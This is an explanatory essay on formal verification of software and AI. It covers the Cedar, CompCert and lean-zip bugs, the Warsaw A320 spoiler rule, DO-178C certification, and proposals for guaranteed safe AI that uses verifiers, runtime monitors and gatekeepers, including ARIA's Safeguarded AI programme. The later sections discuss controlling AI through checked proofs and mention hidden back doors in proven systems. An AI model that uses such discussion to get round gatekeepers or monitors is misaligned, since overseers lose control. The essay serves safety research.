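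Amazon has longer experience with Cedar, a language companies use to write rules about who may access what. To reduce upkeep work, its engineers prove theorems about a simpler model of Cedar, written in Lean, rather than about the production code, which is in Rust. They then run both on large numbers of random inputs and compare the results. The proofs stay valid when someone makes the Rust code faster, and only the comparison has to run again. If someone changes what a rule means, the team also has to update the model and its proofs before releasing a new version.

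*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs and the random tests another 21. The tests matter so much because no theorem connects the model to the Rust code. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, blockchain developers describe starting similarly, with a model based on a design document, before anyone had written the program. They found their first bug at that stage, when it was easy to fix, and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

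*AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* lists SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Microsoft's Azure cloud service, alongside Cedar. Microsoft is taking a third approach with SymCrypt, rewriting parts of it in Rust and using Aeneas, the tool that helped verify con-ron, to prove them correct in Lean. The proofs cover the production code, but engineers first have to replace the old C code, and any C code they haven't replaced remains unproved.

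AI agents can also add proofs to a project gradually. Lean Squad, a group of agents that works this way, has produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding the bugs is useful whatever happens to the theorems. But later changes to the code can break the theorems, so each one adds maintenance work.

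## Whether a proof still holds in a deployed safety-critical system

A proof about a program that controls a car or an aircraft depends on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as on the code. Agents may learn to repair the proof whenever the code changes, but the vehicle or its surroundings can stop matching the model even when the code stays the same.

Suppose engineers prove that a braking controller always stops a car within 50 metres from a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In the simplest model, the brakes slow the car as hard as the tyres' grip allows, and the stopping distance is

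v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. The engineers assume that μ is at least 0.7, as on dry asphalt. The distance is then at most 625 / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81), or about 45 metres, and the theorem follows.

On a wet road, μ may be 0.4. The same car then needs about 80 metres to stop, and at the 50-metre mark it is still travelling at 55 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it only covers roads where μ is at least 0.7.

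The friction assumption was written down, but the formula also assumes that the brakes act instantly, which is easier to miss. If they take a fifth of a second to respond, the car travels another 5 metres before braking and stops after about 50.5 metres, so it overshoots even on a dry road.

A proof about ordinary software also needs a model, and the model can be wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus mention an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept every vote a server cast, while in the real code a server's new vote replaces its old one. Tolmach and Klaus prefer to generate such models from the code by fixed rules. A rule can also be wrong, but correcting it corrects every model made with it, whereas someone has to check each AI translation separately.

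### Bugs found in verified systems

Several groups have tested verified software to see where it fails. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of zlib. The programmer who ran the test first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the Claude agent doing the testing gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and exposed a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++.

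To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Processor arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum was 23. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 could therefore make the program reserve 23 bytes and then read in more data than they could hold. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this error. It didn't contradict lean-zip's theorem, which is about arrays as defined in Lean's logic, where they take up no memory.

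In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's program gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

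One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof. Its first wrong answer was for the expression

−1 <= (1 && x).

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the part of CompCert that reads the C source, which the proof didn't cover. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to move a pointer by 44,432 bytes, although the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't go beyond 32,768, a limit the model left out. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program was produced.

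CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. In the stage that optimises programs, they found no bugs in CompCert but 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC and LLVM do far more optimising, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the six years of testing are good evidence that the proof prevented wrong-code bugs.

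Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, got a similar result for three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They spent more than eight months looking and found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that links the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
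| Verification tools | 3 | A badly timed signal from the operating system could make a tool pass an incorrect program |
| Specification or test case | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies in agreement. The team had searched for protocol bugs, and it found many known ones in mature unverified systems.

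One of Chapar's bugs arose because its method assumes a reliable network, but its servers used a kind of message that the network may deliver twice. Suppose Ann stores "no question yet" and then replaces it with a question. Bob reads the question and stores an answer. If the network then delivers Ann's first message again, the server replaces her question with "no question yet", and a third user sees Bob's answer but not the question.

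The code and specifications where these bugs occurred usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed. That is small enough to test thoroughly, and the toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to do so could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but CompCert and lean-zip fit the same pattern. When there is only limited capacity to test a verified program, it is best used on the code and specifications at the edges of the proof.

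### An aircraft that followed the wrong rule

In all these cases something failed to behave as the proof assumed. Software can also contribute to an accident while doing exactly what its designers required.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had been warned of shifting winds, so they came in fast and with the right wing low. According to the Polish commission that investigated the accident, the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

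During those nine seconds the pilots couldn't use the spoilers, the panels on the wings that press an aircraft onto its wheels, or reverse the engines' thrust. Either would be dangerous in the air, so the designers had allowed them only when the aircraft was certainly on the ground. In simplified form, the rule for the spoilers was:

(left leg compressed and right leg compressed) or wheels spinning fast.

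The left leg was in the air and the right wheels were sliding on water, so neither condition was true. The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but it also listed these design features as a factor. The software had followed its rule, and a valid proof could have shown that it always would.

### What aviation certification asks for

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011, which both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, accept. It sets more objectives the worse the effects of a failure could be:

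| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |

To meet Level A for the Warsaw rule, a tester has to check whether the left leg matters by itself. This means keeping the right leg compressed and the wheels slow, and trying the left leg both compressed and extended. With the left leg extended, the test reproduces the Warsaw landing, and the software passes by keeping the spoilers shut, as the requirement specifies. Any set of tests that meets Level A for this rule must include that case, but none of these tests would show that the rule was dangerous. Judging whether the rule is safe is part of the safety assessment of the whole aircraft,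 which has its own standards.

A supplement, DO-333, allows proofs to replace many of the tests that compare code with its detailed requirements, provided the method is sound and the applicant states and justifies every assumption. Airbus was already using proofs in place of unit tests for some of the A380's software before the supplement came out.

If the proof is about source code, the applicant must still show that the compiled program keeps the property. Some tests on the real hardware also remain compulsory, which makes sense given that CompCert's model of a processor left out a limit. The applicant also has to look for code that no requirement calls for. Testers notice such code when none of their tests reaches it, but a proof that a program meets its requirements may not cover what else the program does.

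A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. If a tool replaces a step in the process and nobody verifies its output, it needs *qualification*, which is evidence that it can be relied on for its task. A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so for Level A software it has to meet the strictest of five levels. A verification tool can only miss an error that is already there, so one of the two least strict levels is enough.

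This rule suits proof checkers well because an AI system that searches for proofs needs no qualification if a qualified checker examines every proof it finds. Similarly, an applicant could treat an AI system that writes code as an unqualified tool and verify everything it produces.

Many of DO-178C's objectives are about how the software was developed. The applicant needs plans, records that link each requirement to the code and back, version control, and reviews by someone other than the author. A program submitted with only a flawless proof wouldn't qualify. An agent could write much of this paperwork, but independent review is harder to provide. The standard lets a tool take the reviewer's place, and a proof checker is a good candidate for checking whether code meets a requirement. But it can't judge whether the requirement is sensible, and a second copy of the model that wrote the requirement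 may well miss any mistake the first one made.

The agencies' recent work on AI has mostly concerned machine-learning components that run on the aircraft, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, rather than AI-written code. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety and the rules on trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025 both concentrate on such components. EASA wants evidence about their training data and training process, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a network. AI-written source code can at least go through DO-178C like any other code.

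In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura predicts that verified code could cut certification for aircraft, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. That may be possible for the tests that a proof can replace, but it seems unlikely for the hardware tests or for the work of discovering that a rule like Warsaw's is wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go much further and prove that AI systems will act safely in the physical world. In a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called this the only path to controllable advanced AI. Their examples included machines that make DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

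Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework with three parts. For an AI system that drives the car in the braking example, they would be:

- a *world model*, which describes what the AI's actions lead to, here the physics of braking and the range of possible friction;
- a *safety specification*, which states what must not happen, here that the car fails to stop within the clear distance ahead;
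- a *verifier*, which lets an action through only with a proof that it meets the specification in the world model.

The AI proposes a speed, and the verifier allows it if the car could still stop in time on the most slippery road in the model. With a clear distance d, the highest safe speed is √(2μgd). For 50 metres this gives:

| Lowest friction in the model | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry) | 94 km/h |
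| 0.4 (wet) | 71 km/h |
| 0.1 (ice) | 36 km/h |

Nora Ammann, who now runs a British research programme on this approach, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model need only be a *sound overapproximation*, which means that it may allow for things that never happen but must not exclude anything that does. A model that puts friction somewhere between 0.1 and 1 is vague but very probably true. However, allowing for more conditions can restrict the system more. In the table, a car that always allows for ice can't go faster than 36 km/h with 50 metres clear, even on a dry summer's day.

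For more complicated machines, the proof can take the form of a *barrier certificate*. Suppose a steering controller halves the car's distance from the centre of its lane every tenth of a second, while gusts of wind push the car up to 10 centimetres in that time. A car within 20 centimetres of the centre will still be within 10 + 10 = 20 centimetres a tenth of a second later, so a car that starts inside that band never leaves it. If the gusts reach 15 centimetres, the band no longer works, because a car at its edge could end up 10 + 15 = 25 centimetres from the centre. The band works like a loop invariant, and it is a certificate in the same sense as Cole's factors, because one line of arithmetic is enough to check it, however hard it was to find. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, hopes that AI can find such certificates for systems like power grids, where the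 controller may itself be a neural network and nobody could write the certificate by hand.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

The best-known critique, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has one for any machine in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Even if verification removed all the software risk, the failure rate would fall only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

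Dickson also thinks the advocates promise too much. An engineer can estimate how often a bridge or a drone will fail, but the advocates want guarantees. Ammann answers that engineers don't have to choose between the two, because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 per cent that some part overheats. That is a fair correction, but such a proof still depends on estimates. If friction drops below 0.4 on at most one stop in a thousand, a car that keeps to the 71 km/h limit will overshoot at most once in a thousand stops. The proof derives the overshoot rate from the friction rate, which someone still has to estimate by measuring roads.

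The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. In 2024 scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

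A reader who commented on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, since the proposal was for machines that can't make *certain* pathogens, which is a much easier specification. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and one could prove, without simulating any cells, that it never makes anything on the list. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous virus that nobody had listed. Dickson and the commenter are each right about the specification they had in mind, but nobody knows how to write the one people most want, which would also cover unlisted viruses.

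Ammann points out that a crude model is often good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation that used three extra springs in place of the bat's soft rubber, the hardest part to model. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners but none of the advanced players. However, Ammann concedes that nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the robot is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that it is sound.

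When a model might be wrong, Ammann would add a *runtime monitor*, which compares the machine's surroundings with the model while the machine runs and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. The car could measure friction and slow down when it starts to rain. The backup can also make the proof easier. Before each move, one proves that plain braking could still stop the car afterwards. The backup can then always take over, so one doesn't have to prove that everything the AI driver will ever do is safe.

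The braking theorem's guarantee holds only while friction is high enough, so the car still needs monitoring to detect when friction is too low. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The same reader said it was "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound models that are tight enough to be useful. That is too strong for braking distances, where engineers have good physics and a century of data, but it is a reasonable view of viruses.

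Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models, at least until it was far beyond human experts. AI has come to help with proofs faster than almost anyone expected, but whether the prediction about models will hold is still an open question. The agents that proved theorems about Signal and 123 open-source libraries relied on models of processors. Processor makers publish manuals that state what each instruction does, but no such manual exists for influenza.

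Anyone can recheck a proof in Lean, but someone who buys a DNA machine with a proof of safety can't easily tell whether it is the machine described in the proof. It might have a faulty chip or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the system at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need constant physical inspections. Ammann's thesis lists the same problem among its open questions, saying that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about this system "and not some other system".

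### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, started it in 2024. The plan was to show that AI could control systems like energy networks under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

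In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explained that general AI models were improving too fast for it to be worth building specialised ones. It cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says this was because the programme's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available proved false. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

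Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, has also changed direction. The podcast page *Alignment with Awakening* quotes him as saying he had been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" and reports that he has lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent. He is now interested in whether AI systems can come to share sound moral values, which no one has specified.

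ARIA says it moved the programme to cybersecurity because of urgency and the speed of AI progress. Dickson's objections are also weakest there, since attackers and defenders of software both work inside a machine that people designed. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is a good precedent. Hired attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles that used seL4 and other verified components, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. According to Ammann, the components withstood the attacks.

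The programme is due to end in late 2027. Some work on physical systems continues, and one team is still modelling how medicines get from factories to patients. But the open call for proposals on ARIA's current programme page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, built in eight-week cycles. Applicants have to state which attacks and assumptions each proof covers, and a separate team then tries to break into the finished system.
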